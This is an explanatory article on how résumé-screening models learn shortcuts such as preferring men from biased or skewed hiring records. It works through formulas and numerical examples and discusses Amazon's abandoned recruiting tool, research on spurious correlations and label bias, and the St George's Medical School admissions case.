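# Shortcut learning from biased hiring records: why a résumé screener learns to prefer men and fails on new applicants

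## How a screener learns from past hiring, and what happened at Amazon

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model does well on data like its training data by following a rule its designers did not intend, and then does badly when the data change. In a common example, a company that has mostly hired men for its technical jobs trains a model on its hiring records to pick out promising applicants. The model learns to prefer men because men got the jobs more often in those records. When many able women are among the new applicants, the model ranks these women too low.

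A résumé screener is a model that scores or ranks job applicants from their résumés. Employers want screeners mainly because they get too many applications to read properly. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied a Fortune 500 firm that receives about 200 applications per opening and rejects 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. They also cite a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

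### Building a screener

Vendors of hiring software publish little about how their products work. Li and colleagues built their own screener from the firm's archives and documented it, so it makes a good worked example.

They started with 88,666 applications, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They turned each application into a list of features, which are properties of the input that a model can use. These included degrees, quantitative background, internships, work at a Fortune 500 company and attendance at a highly ranked university, along with gender and ethnicity. Other screeners use the text itself. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, gave a neural network the words of each résumé plus some details of the job, so every word was a possible feature.

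The model also needs a label for each past applicant, meaning the recorded answer it will learn to predict. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, and Li and colleagues think most commercial hiring tools do it. One possible label is whether a recruiter chose to interview the applicant, which is known for every applicant. Another is whether the applicant was eventually hired, counting everyone who never had an interview as a "no". Li and colleagues rejected both because they mix up a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. They trained only on people who had interviews, and used "hired" or "not hired" as the label. Even that label depends on the judgement of managers, who may have treated groups differently.

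Then comes training. The model begins with random parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. It gives a past applicant some probability of being hired, a loss function measures how far that prediction is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction lands closer. The loop repeats over the records many times. The goal of ordinary training is the lowest average error on the training records, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, gives the standard formula:

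$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of applicant $i$, $y_i$ for the label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ for the loss and $N$ for the number of records. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of getting the job, the loss is about 0.11 if the applicant got it and about 2.30 if not. The formula has no term for ability or for why a feature correlates with a label, so any feature that lowers the average loss is useful to the model.

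Finally, the developers need to know whether the model works on people it has not seen. They usually run a held-out test, in which they set aside a random share of the records before training and measure the model on that share afterwards. For example, Parasurama and Sedoc also trained models to guess an applicant's gender from a résumé. They used 80% of the résumés for training, 10% for evaluation along the way, and the last 10% for the test. Because the records are split at random, the test records come from the same source as the training records. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

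Li and colleagues trained their models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on applicants from 2018 and 2019, because a real firm would also train on past applicants and use the model on future ones. Their first model ranked an interviewed applicant who was hired above one who was not 64% of the time, while random ranking would score 50%. That is modest, but the model still did better than the recruiters. The researchers estimate that 32% of the applicants it selected would have been hired, compared with 10% of those the recruiters selected.

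### Four kinds of decision rule

A trained model is a rule that turns features into a decision. Many rules can fit the same records, so a good score does not show which one a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sorted such rules by how widely each one works and illustrated this with a toy experiment.

Researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape.

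At least three rules would have passed the first test: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper in The Gradient, points out that shape and position were equally valid answers given the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People prefer shape because they already know what a star is.

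The table below sets out the taxonomy, with a hiring example added for each kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Fits the training data | Passes a held-out test | Works when the data change | Stars and moons | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | No | No | No | Answer "star" at any white pixel | Recommend anyone who lists a phone number |
| Overfitting rule | Yes | No | No | Memorise the training pictures | Memorise which individuals got jobs |
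| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No | Go by position | Prefer men |
| Intended solution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go by shape | Judge evidence of ability |

A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails when a correlation it relies on changes. The intended solution is the rule the designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, because nothing in the data marks one rule as the right one. They also note that people turn to machine learning for complex problems because they mostly cannot write down the intended solution. Hiring is clearly such a problem. If a manager could state exactly what makes a good engineer, the company would not need to train a model on old résumés.

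The same scheme applies to hiring, except that the label "hired" records only a manager's decision, while the label "star" records what is actually in the picture. If the managers' decisions were unfair, a rule that judged ability perfectly could do worse on the held-out test than a rule that copied the managers.

### Amazon's recruiting engine

The best-known real case is a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Reuters first reported the story in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), and later accounts rely heavily on that article. Dastin drew on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously.

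Amazon began the work in 2014, and its team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could crawl the web for candidates worth recruiting, and the tool rated candidates from one to five stars. One person familiar with the project said the hope was to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

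By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not treating men and women alike for software developer jobs and other technical posts. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as knowing particular programming languages. This is unsurprising, because a skill that nearly everyone lists does little to distinguish applicants. According to one person, the system favoured candidates who described their work with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

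Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms, but the sources said the models could still sort applicants in other discriminatory ways.

Besides showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which the sources blamed on the underlying data. The results were almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon kept a much reduced version of the system for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles.

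*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Arab News, 2018) reported that Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said only that it was committed to workplace diversity and equality. A later version of the story added Amazon's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources had said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute this. Both statements can be true only if looking at a recommendation does not count as evaluating a candidate, and Amazon did not elaborate.

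Amazon has since gone back to automated screening. On an undated page about its hiring, Amazon says it uses technology during initial screening to assess how well candidates fit a role, and that candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result than those it evaluated without the technology. On another page, it says that for some roles a model can move candidates forward before a recruiter has read the résumé, and that staff monitor outcomes by gender and race. Amazon now also sells such software. CGTN (2026) reported the April launch of Connect Talent, which helps other employers find, screen and interview applicants for large-scale hiring.

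### What Reuters did not report

The biggest gap in the Amazon story is the label, meaning what the models were trained to predict. Dastin wrote that they learned by observing patterns in résumés submitted to the company, but he did not specify the label, and later writers have described it differently. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, assumed that the software received the résumés of Amazon's current engineers and looked for similar ones. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) likewise says Amazon trained the model on its own workforce, and adds that it marked down non-white people, which Reuters never reported. Parasurama and Sedoc wrote that the model had learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired.

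Reuters attributed the bias to most of the résumés coming from men, but that alone is not enough to make a model trained to predict who was hired prefer men. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires, so being a man was not associated with being hired. The supervised screener trained on those records showed no preference for men. Women were 41% of the people it selected for interview, compared with 34% of those the recruiters selected. Black and Hispanic candidates, however, made up 13% of applications and under 5% of hires, and the same screener cut their share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2%.

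If Amazon's models predicted hiring, the women in the records were probably hired at a lower rate than the men, because a mostly male pool would not by itself explain the penalty. If the models instead scored résumés by how closely they resembled those of existing engineers, a mostly male set of résumés could be enough to cause it. The public record does not establish which method Amazon used.

Reuters also did not say what type of model Amazon used, how many stars an applicant lost for the word "women's", or whether anyone had removed names from the résumés. It gave no accuracy figure or held-out test result, which limits how well the case can serve as an example of a shortcut. A shortcut by definition scores well on data like the training data, and a tool with near-random results may not have scored well on anything. A screener that recommends only men is a simplified version of the Amazon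 case, because the sources described penalties but did not say that the tool excluded women.

Some later accounts also make stronger claims than Reuters did. Geirhos and colleagues count the tool among deep neural networks and write that gender was such a strong predictor that removing applicants' names would not help, because the model "always found a way around". Their only source is the Reuters article, which doesn't mention removing names and reports a worry about what the models might do after the edits. Fortune (2018) wrote that the team had decided it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate. The stronger claim may well be true of screeners in general, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

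### The argument in five premises

Behind the simplified case stands a general argument about why such a screener goes wrong:

1. The records tie gender to the label. In them, men got hired at a higher rate than women.
2. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, and it favours features that are easy for the model to extract.
3. A model can read gender from a résumé that never states it, using proxies, which are permitted features that give the missing one away.
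4. A held-out test cannot expose the rule, because the test records contain the same tie between gender and hiring.
5. Where the company uses the model, the tie is weaker or absent.

Therefore the model fails there. It goes on ranking men above women who are just as able or abler.

A model trained on records that link gender to hiring does not necessarily use gender. *UNMASK* distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label from the smaller set that a trained model relies on. How strongly training pushes a model to use gender when résumés also contain evidence of ability has to be measured.

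Held-out tests don't reveal that the model will fail on the new applicants, which is why a careful company might use it anyway. The model would fail on them even if the tests could detect the problem.

This explanation depends mostly on the claim that the link between gender and hiring weakens once the screener is in use. If the managers who make the final decisions go on preferring men exactly as before, gender predicts hiring among the new applicants as well as it did among the old ones, and the screener keeps performing well by the company's own records. Able women still lose out, but the fault lies in the decisions that the model learned to predict.

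## When gender predicts the outcome without bearing on ability

Suppose a company's records label every past employee "good" or "poor", and each label correctly describes how well that person did the job. Gender can still predict the label, even if being a man does nothing to make someone a better engineer. A model can therefore learn to prefer men from accurate data.

Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation, but they mean different things by "spurious". *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how the field uses the term. Very few of the 65 papers in the survey's first round relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not use it, or using it was harmful. A screener that prefers men may be objectionable on all four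 grounds, which makes them easy to confuse.

### A link that changes, or a link that is not causal

Under the statistical definition, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but changes in other settings. A setting might be another year, employer or country. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give the example of a model that recognises cows by the grass behind them. This works on pictures from Ireland and fails on pictures from India, where many cows stand in city streets. Applied to gender, their condition for a stable link between settings 1 and 2 is

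$$\mathbb{E}_1[Y \mid G=g] = \mathbb{E}_2[Y \mid G=g]$$

where $G$ is gender and $Y$ is 1 for a good performer and 0 for a poor one. If 90% of the men in the old records were good and only 60% of next year's male applicants are, the link is unstable.

Under the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if changing the feature alone would not change the right answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a requirement on models. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as gender, and let $X(z)$ be the résumé that an applicant would have had if $Z$ had been $z$, with everything else left alone. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

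$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

In other words, the applicant's résumé gets the same score as the one she would have had as a man. The two résumés can differ in more than the name, because gender can also influence which clubs people join and whether they take parental leave.

The result of the test depends on what one imagines changing. Adding a line to a résumé does not make anyone better at the job, so if the test applied to the words themselves, every line would be spurious, including a high score on a programming exam. The score is informative because ability produces it, as an illness produces symptoms. Gender is different because, in the simplified case, neither gender nor ability affects the other.

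A correlation can be spurious under the causal definition but not under the statistical one. In an example from Bell and Wang, the brightness of the night sky correlates with the range of the tides because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing one would not change the other, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But it is stable, and a model could use it to predict the tides reasonably well.

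The same can happen in hiring. A company might find most of its men through referrals from senior engineers and most of its women through a trainee scheme, and referred people might tend to perform better. If the company keeps both routes for ten years, gender predicts performance in each of those years. The link is spurious in the causal sense the whole time, but it becomes spurious in the statistical sense only when recruitment changes.

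In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models predict more accurately in new settings when they use only causal features. For 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, they picked out the features they were confident had a causal influence on the outcome. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, in both the original setting and a new one.

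Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these tasks were a poor test. In three datasets where the causal models had done especially badly, many features classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in a task about income, had some of the least stable links to the outcome, while many of the other features hardly shifted. In their own simulation, restricting the model to the causal feature hurt performance when nothing changed but helped when they reversed the non-causal links. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, reached a compatible mathematical result for linear models, showing that causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

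A company can't conclude that a correlation will stop holding just because it isn't causal. It also needs to know how its applicants will change.

For a résumé screener, a link between a feature and the hiring outcome is best called spurious if it holds in the records for some reason other than the feature's bearing on ability. A feature can bear on ability by contributing to it, as training does, or by resulting from it, as a test score does.

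### How accurate records come to favour men

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways a non-causal link can arise. One is a common cause, or confounder. In the referral example, the recruitment route influences both the gender mix of the people it brings in and how likely they are to do well. Women who came through referrals may do just as well as men who did, but a model that isn't given the route can use gender as a proxy for it.

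The other is selection into the records. A company has performance records only for people it employed. Suppose men and women in the profession are equally able, but a rival offers better parental leave and attracts many of the most able women. The women the company employs will then be less able, on average, than the men. Each label is correct, but the records misrepresent the profession. Selection can also favour women. If managers held women to a higher standard when hiring, the women they hired would on average outperform the men, and a model trained on performance might learn to prefer women.

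Li and colleagues knew hiring outcomes only for applicants the Fortune 500 firm had interviewed, so they estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar features. This works only if recruiters weren't choosing whom to interview based on signs of quality missing from the data. The firm had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. Applicants who got past the strict recruiters did no better afterwards than those who got past the lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden quality. Most companies do not assign applicants to recruiters at random and could not run this check.

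A link can also arise because the outcome produces the feature. For example, a company might train its screener on the current profiles of its staff rather than the résumés they originally sent. Men who do well get invitations to a men's mentoring circle and add it to their profiles. Membership then predicts good performance only because good performance led to it. Doing well doesn't change anyone's gender, but it can add traces of gender to profiles. Those traces predict success, and a model can learn them just as easily.

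In small datasets, a trait can also predict the outcome by coincidence. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* describes a résumé tool that found that being named Jared and having played lacrosse were the two factors most predictive of success. OnLabor presents this as human bias carried over from past decisions. It might also have been due to chance or a common cause, such as a wealthy upbringing, but the description is too brief to tell.

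The origin of a misleading link makes little difference to whether ordinary training picks it up. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created misleading features in three text datasets by each of the three routes: a common cause, selection, and a feature produced by the label. Models trained the ordinary way scored between 74% and 93% on data with the same link, and between 12% and 76% when the researchers reversed it. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of dataset and route, and no route was consistently the worst. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to models trained in full.

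### The most accurate rule on tilted records

For example, a company might have 1,000 correctly labelled records: 450 good men, 50 poor men, 50 good women and 450 poor women. Guessing "good" for every man and "poor" for every woman would be right 90% of the time. The records include as many women as men, so a shortage of women doesn't explain why gender predicts the label.

The records also contain one piece of real evidence, the result of a programming test. Of the good performers, 80% passed, and of the poor performers, 80% failed. These rates are the same for men and women, so the test result is independent of gender once the label is known.

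| People in the records | Good | Poor | Share who are good | Log-odds of being good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 360 | 10 | 97% | 3.58 |
| Men who failed | 90 | 40 | 69% | 0.81 |
| Women who passed | 40 | 90 | 31% | −0.81 |
| Women who failed | 10 | 360 | 3% | −3.58 |

The last column makes it easy to compare the weight of the two features. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being good divided by the chance of being poor, and they are positive when "good" is more likely. Because the test and gender are independent given the label, their contributions simply add up:

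$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good}\mid g,s)}{P(\text{poor}\mid g,s)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})} + \ln\frac{P(g\mid\text{good})}{P(g\mid\text{poor})} + \ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{good})}{P(s\mid\text{poor})}$$

Here $g$ is gender and $s$ is the test result. The first term on the right is zero because half of the people are good. Being a man adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9 = 2.20$, and being a woman subtracts the same amount. A pass adds $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 = 1.39$, and a fail subtracts it. Since 1.39 is less than 2.20, the test result cannot outweigh gender.

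The most accurate rule on these records is therefore to recommend every man and no woman. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a rule that uses only the test classifies 800 correctly. Also recommending the women who passed would add 40 good performers and 90 poor ones, and accuracy would drop to 85%. If the screener ranks people instead, it puts men who failed the test above women who passed it.

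Even a perfect learner would arrive at this rule, because in these records women who passed really did turn out worse than men who failed. Ten million records in the same proportions would only make the learner more certain. The problem is how these particular men and women came to be in the records, which is information the records do not contain. The rule does badly once able women apply in larger numbers.

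Kamath and colleagues analysed the same construction with slightly different numbers. One feature matched the label 75% of the time, and a spurious one matched it 90% of the time in one training setting and 80% in another. The rule with the lowest error based its yes-or-no decisions entirely on the spurious feature. They had simplified this setup from Colored MNIST, a test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that uses handwritten digits in red or green, with the colour linked to the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way also relied on the colour in that test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built versions in which the colour link came from the label, a common cause or selection.

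In another experiment, the reliable feature matched the label more often (90% of the time) than the spurious one did (75% to 80%). The decisions followed the reliable feature, but the spurious one still moved the scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, two cases with the same favourable reliable feature scored 0.94 and 0.45. If a screener worked this way, a simple cut-off might hide the effect of gender, but a ranking would still put some women below equally qualified men.

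More evidence of ability helps. Suppose the company also has a work sample that matches the label 80% of the time and, given the label, is independent of the test and of gender. Passing both adds 2.77 to the log-odds, more than the 2.20 that a woman loses for her gender. Women who pass both have a 64% chance of being good, so the best rule now recommends them, and it rejects men who fail both. It finds 32 of the 50 good women, and its accuracy rises to 92.8%. But women still need to pass both, while men need to pass only one. The improvement also depends on the work sample being new evidence, since a second score that repeated the first would add nothing.

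Grunenwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in real biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained models to tell the two apart. People had the gender typical of their profession in 99% of one training set and 80% of the other, and the test set reversed the link. Models trained in the ordinary way averaged 28% accuracy on the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies and 58% on the five least similar pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy was 8%. In the researchers' explanation, gender matters more when the rest of the text does less to separate the professions, although similarity did not account for all the differences. They had also added noise to a quarter of the labels, which weakened the genuine evidence.

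A screener that ignores gender can still recommend different numbers of men and women. In the example with one test, a screener that uses only the test recommends 370 of the 500 men and 130 of the 500 women, because more of the men in these records are good. But it recommends the same share of good men as of good women, 80%. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the label causes the features, as ability causes test results, a counterfactually invariant model must recommend equally good men and women at the same rate. The rule "recommend every man" fails this requirement because it recommends all of the good men and none of the good women. Meeting the requirement doesn't prove that a model is invariant, because equal rates are a property of groups and invariance is defined for individuals.

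### Hard cases

In the worked example, gender is unrelated to ability by assumption. With real résumé features, it can be harder to tell whether they are related to ability.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that are irrelevant to a label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. Replacing Spielberg's name in a film review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Deleting the word "not" may reverse the opinion, although "not" alone doesn't determine it. Amazon's tool marked down phrases like "women's chess club captain". A fair reader should treat "women's" like the director's name, since "men's chess club captain" would be just as impressive. "Captain" is some evidence of leadership, though not enough to justify hiring an engineer, and a model that ignored the whole phrase would lose that evidence.

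Judging that the word "women's" has no bearing on ability takes some knowledge of chess clubs. If the women's club had five members and the men's club had two hundred, the word would indicate something about how hard it was to become captain. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge.

A career gap is harder to classify. Two years away may leave a programmer's knowledge out of date, which bears on ability. But women take more time off to look after children, so a gap is also correlated with gender. Comparing people of the same gender helps separate the two. If men with gaps do worse than other men, and women with gaps do worse than other women, the gap carries some information beyond gender. If the difference disappears within each gender, the model was probably using the gap to guess gender.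 A gap may also reduce ability in a fast-moving field but not in a slow one, in which case the link is causal but varies between settings.

If gender influences who takes time off work, a counterfactually invariant model cannot use the part of an employment gap that comes from gender. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that such a model leaves out this information even when it would be useful in every setting.

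In a job such as moving furniture, physical strength matters, and men are stronger on average. Gender therefore predicts performance through strength, and it will do so at any company where the work is equally heavy. This link is not spurious under either definition. Some researchers doubt that sex can count as a cause, because nobody can manipulate it in an experiment. Nastl and Hardt mention this debate but treat sex as a cause.

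A lifting test would still be a much better predictor than gender, because it measures what the job needs and strong women would get credit for their strength. If strength is the only reason gender matters, gender adds no information once the employer has an accurate test result. A strictly invariant model could not use the unadjusted test result either, because gender influences strength. Veitch and colleagues note that their requirement is equivalent to a standard called counterfactual fairness, and they leave it to the analyst to decide which links are spurious in each application. An employer may have good moral or legal reasons to ignore gender when hiring furniture movers, but those reasons do not depend on the correlation being spurious.

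## When the past decisions were themselves unfair

Most companies have a record of whom their managers hired, not a correct label for every past applicant. Some of those managers may have turned down able women because they were women. Researchers call a recorded outcome a biased label when it differs from the true one because the decision-makers treated groups differently.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), a theoretical paper on fairness and accuracy, gives a simple model of how biased labels arise. Every person starts with a true label, but in the disadvantaged group each positive label flips to negative with some fixed probability. The people whose labels flip are still qualified, but a screener trained on the records treats them as examples of poor applicants.

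Unfair past decisions are a different problem from a misleading correlation in accurate records. When a rival firm attracts the ablest women, the company's performance records are still correct. But if a manager rejects a woman he would have hired if she were a man, her gender helped determine the label. A model that uses gender then correctly predicts the recorded decision. The link between gender and the label is spurious if the company wants to find able people, but genuine if it wants to predict its managers' decisions.

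### An accurate model of unfair managers

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company, and half of each group are qualified. The managers hire every qualified man and a few unqualified men, but only a fifth of the qualified women.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Share hired | Best prediction of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 250 | 250 | 100% | Hired |
| Unqualified men | 250 | 50 | 20% | Not hired |
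| Qualified women | 250 | 50 | 20% | Not hired |
| Unqualified women | 250 | 0 | 0% | Not hired |

A model that sees both gender and qualification makes the fewest mistakes by predicting the more common outcome in each row. It therefore recommends only the qualified men, leaving out even the 50 women the managers hired. The next table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

| Rule | Accuracy on the hiring record | Accuracy on true qualification |
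|---|---|---|
| Recommend qualified men only | 90% | 75% |
| Recommend everyone who is qualified | 75% | 100% |
| Recommend all men | 75% | 50% |

When scored against the past hiring decisions, the perfect rule does no better than recommending every man. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model will pick the one that rejects all 250 qualified women.

The managers' decisions were also right about qualification 75% of the time, so the model is no better than they were at telling who is qualified. It corrects their 50 mistakes in favour of unqualified men but makes 50 new ones against qualified women.

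The company had as many female applicants as male ones, and the women were just as qualified. Collecting more women's résumés would not have helped, because the same managers would have rejected most of those women too.

Biased labels can also mislead a fairness audit. Many common fairness measures compare a model's output with the "true" labels in a test set. One such measure is the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom the model recommends anyway, which auditors often want to be equal across groups. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on checking production systems for fairness, points out that these comparisons assume the labels are accurate, and that researchers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

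In the example, the rule that recommends only qualified men has a false positive rate of zero for both men and women, so it passes. The fair rule, which recommends everyone who is qualified, counts as biased by this measure. Its rate is zero for men and 44% for women, because 200 of the 450 women without a job offer were qualified.

### How much bias a model picks up

True labels are almost never known in real hiring, unlike in an invented example. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) addressed this by adding a known amount of bias to real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth, while acknowledging that the scores might already be biased. Then they raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average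 of $b$ points each, and trained models on the altered scores.

The models did not receive gender as an input. They received embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, along with some structured data. To measure the models' bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They showed that the average gap between the two versions' scores should be

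$$\text{gap}(b) = \text{gap}(0) + 2b \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(X_m) - \pi(X_f)\big]$$

where $X_m$ and $X_f$ are the male and female versions and $\pi$ is the probability, given the embedding, that the applicant is a man. If the embedding carried no trace of gender, the last term would be zero and the model would not pick up the added bias. If the embedding gave gender away completely, the model would pick up all of it. The researchers estimated the term at 0.91.

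At the largest bias the researchers tried, $b = 2.5$, the formula scores the male version of an application about 3.9 points higher than the female version. When they admitted the top 20% by predicted score, almost no women got in. The average true score of the admitted group also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

The bias in this experiment is crude. Every woman loses a random number of points, with the same average loss for all women. Real evaluators might mark down only mothers, or only women applying for senior jobs. The researchers expect the general pattern to hold elsewhere, but have tested it at only one programme.

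### A shortcut, or the wrong target?

Researchers disagree on whether a screener that copies unfair decisions has learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues link some, but not all, problems of unfair algorithmic decisions to shortcut learning. They count Amazon's tool as an example, although they also describe it as trained on previous human decisions. They add that a model may come to depend entirely on a predictive feature even if that feature is only an artefact of the dataset.

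In the example with the unfair managers, the managers did use gender in their decisions, so it is not an artefact, and the model learned to use it too. On this view, the model has learned its task well, but the company gave it the wrong task.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) offers a way to measure how much of a gap comes from the choice of task. Let $f$ be what the employer cares about, $g$ the outcome it trains the model to predict, and $D$ the difference between the two groups' averages. The bias that comes from choosing the wrong outcome is

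$$D(g) - D(f)$$

The paper attributes any further bias to the choice of inputs or to the training procedure. In the example, men and women are equally qualified, so $D(f)$ is zero. The managers hired 60% of the men and 10% of the women, so $D(g)$ is 50 percentage points. The model recommends 50% of the men and none of the women, also a 50-point gap, so the choice of label accounts for the whole gap.

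Whether the same model meets the definition of a shortcut depends on who judges the next applicants. If the same managers judge them, the model's accuracy in predicting their decisions stays at 90%. If fair managers take over, the model shows a shortcut's typical failure: its accuracy drops to 75% because gender is no longer linked to hiring.

It seems more useful to say that this model learned the wrong target, because that description helps identify the right fix. If the records are accurate but happen to contain few able women, a model can learn that gender is unreliable from the records of a company with many able women. But adding records from more companies only reinforces the pattern if managers everywhere reject able women, so the model needs a better label.

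Training data can contain biased decisions, be a biased sample, or both. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) credits this distinction to Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Reuters explained the Amazon case by noting that most of the résumés came from men, which is a problem with the sample. People retelling the case often say instead that Amazon's managers had preferred men, which would be a problem with the decisions.

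Isley and colleagues add a third possible explanation for Amazon's penalty on the word "women's". If a model's inputs leave out something that matters for the job and is more common in one gender, the model can use gendered words as a proxy for it, even when every label is fair. This happened in their own data, where their model scored the female version of an application 0.64 points higher on average before they added any bias, though with a wide margin of error. The admissions officers did not seem to be the cause, because the gap between men's and women's actual scores was small and not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for a detailed list of qualifications. A model's penalty on one gender is therefore not proof that the people who produced its labels penalised that gender too.

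### St George's Hospital Medical School

At St George's, a medical school in London, investigators could read the rules of the program that screened applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing the program in the 1970s to do the first round of student selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on their written applications alone, and about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so the first round decided most applicants' chances. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped that a program would treat applicants more consistently than people did.

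*A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), described how he built it. He analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote a program to match, and modified it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

Franglen seems to have adjusted the program by hand, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense, although some later accounts describe the old admission files as training data. But he judged the program as someone who trains a screener on past decisions would, by how well it agreed with the people it would replace.

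The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants with non-European names lost 15 points, and women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

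Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by chance. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office in November 1986 where an administrator was entering applications. He asked the administrator to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When the same applicant was marked as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. Lower scores were evidently better, so the penalties added points. The 18-point difference equals the 15 points for race plus the three for sex.

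The administrator, William Evans, had already raised concerns in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep them confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. In a later internal review, Franglen assured staff that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), a record of a parliamentary answer four days later, states that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school later offered places to three of the applicants it had turned down.

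Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program had copied an existing bias rather than adding a new one. The penalties certainly came from the selectors' preferences, but the program's close overall agreement with the panel does not prove that the two were equally biased. In the example with the unfair managers, a rule that rejects every woman agrees with 90% of the managers' decisions, even though the managers hired 50 women.

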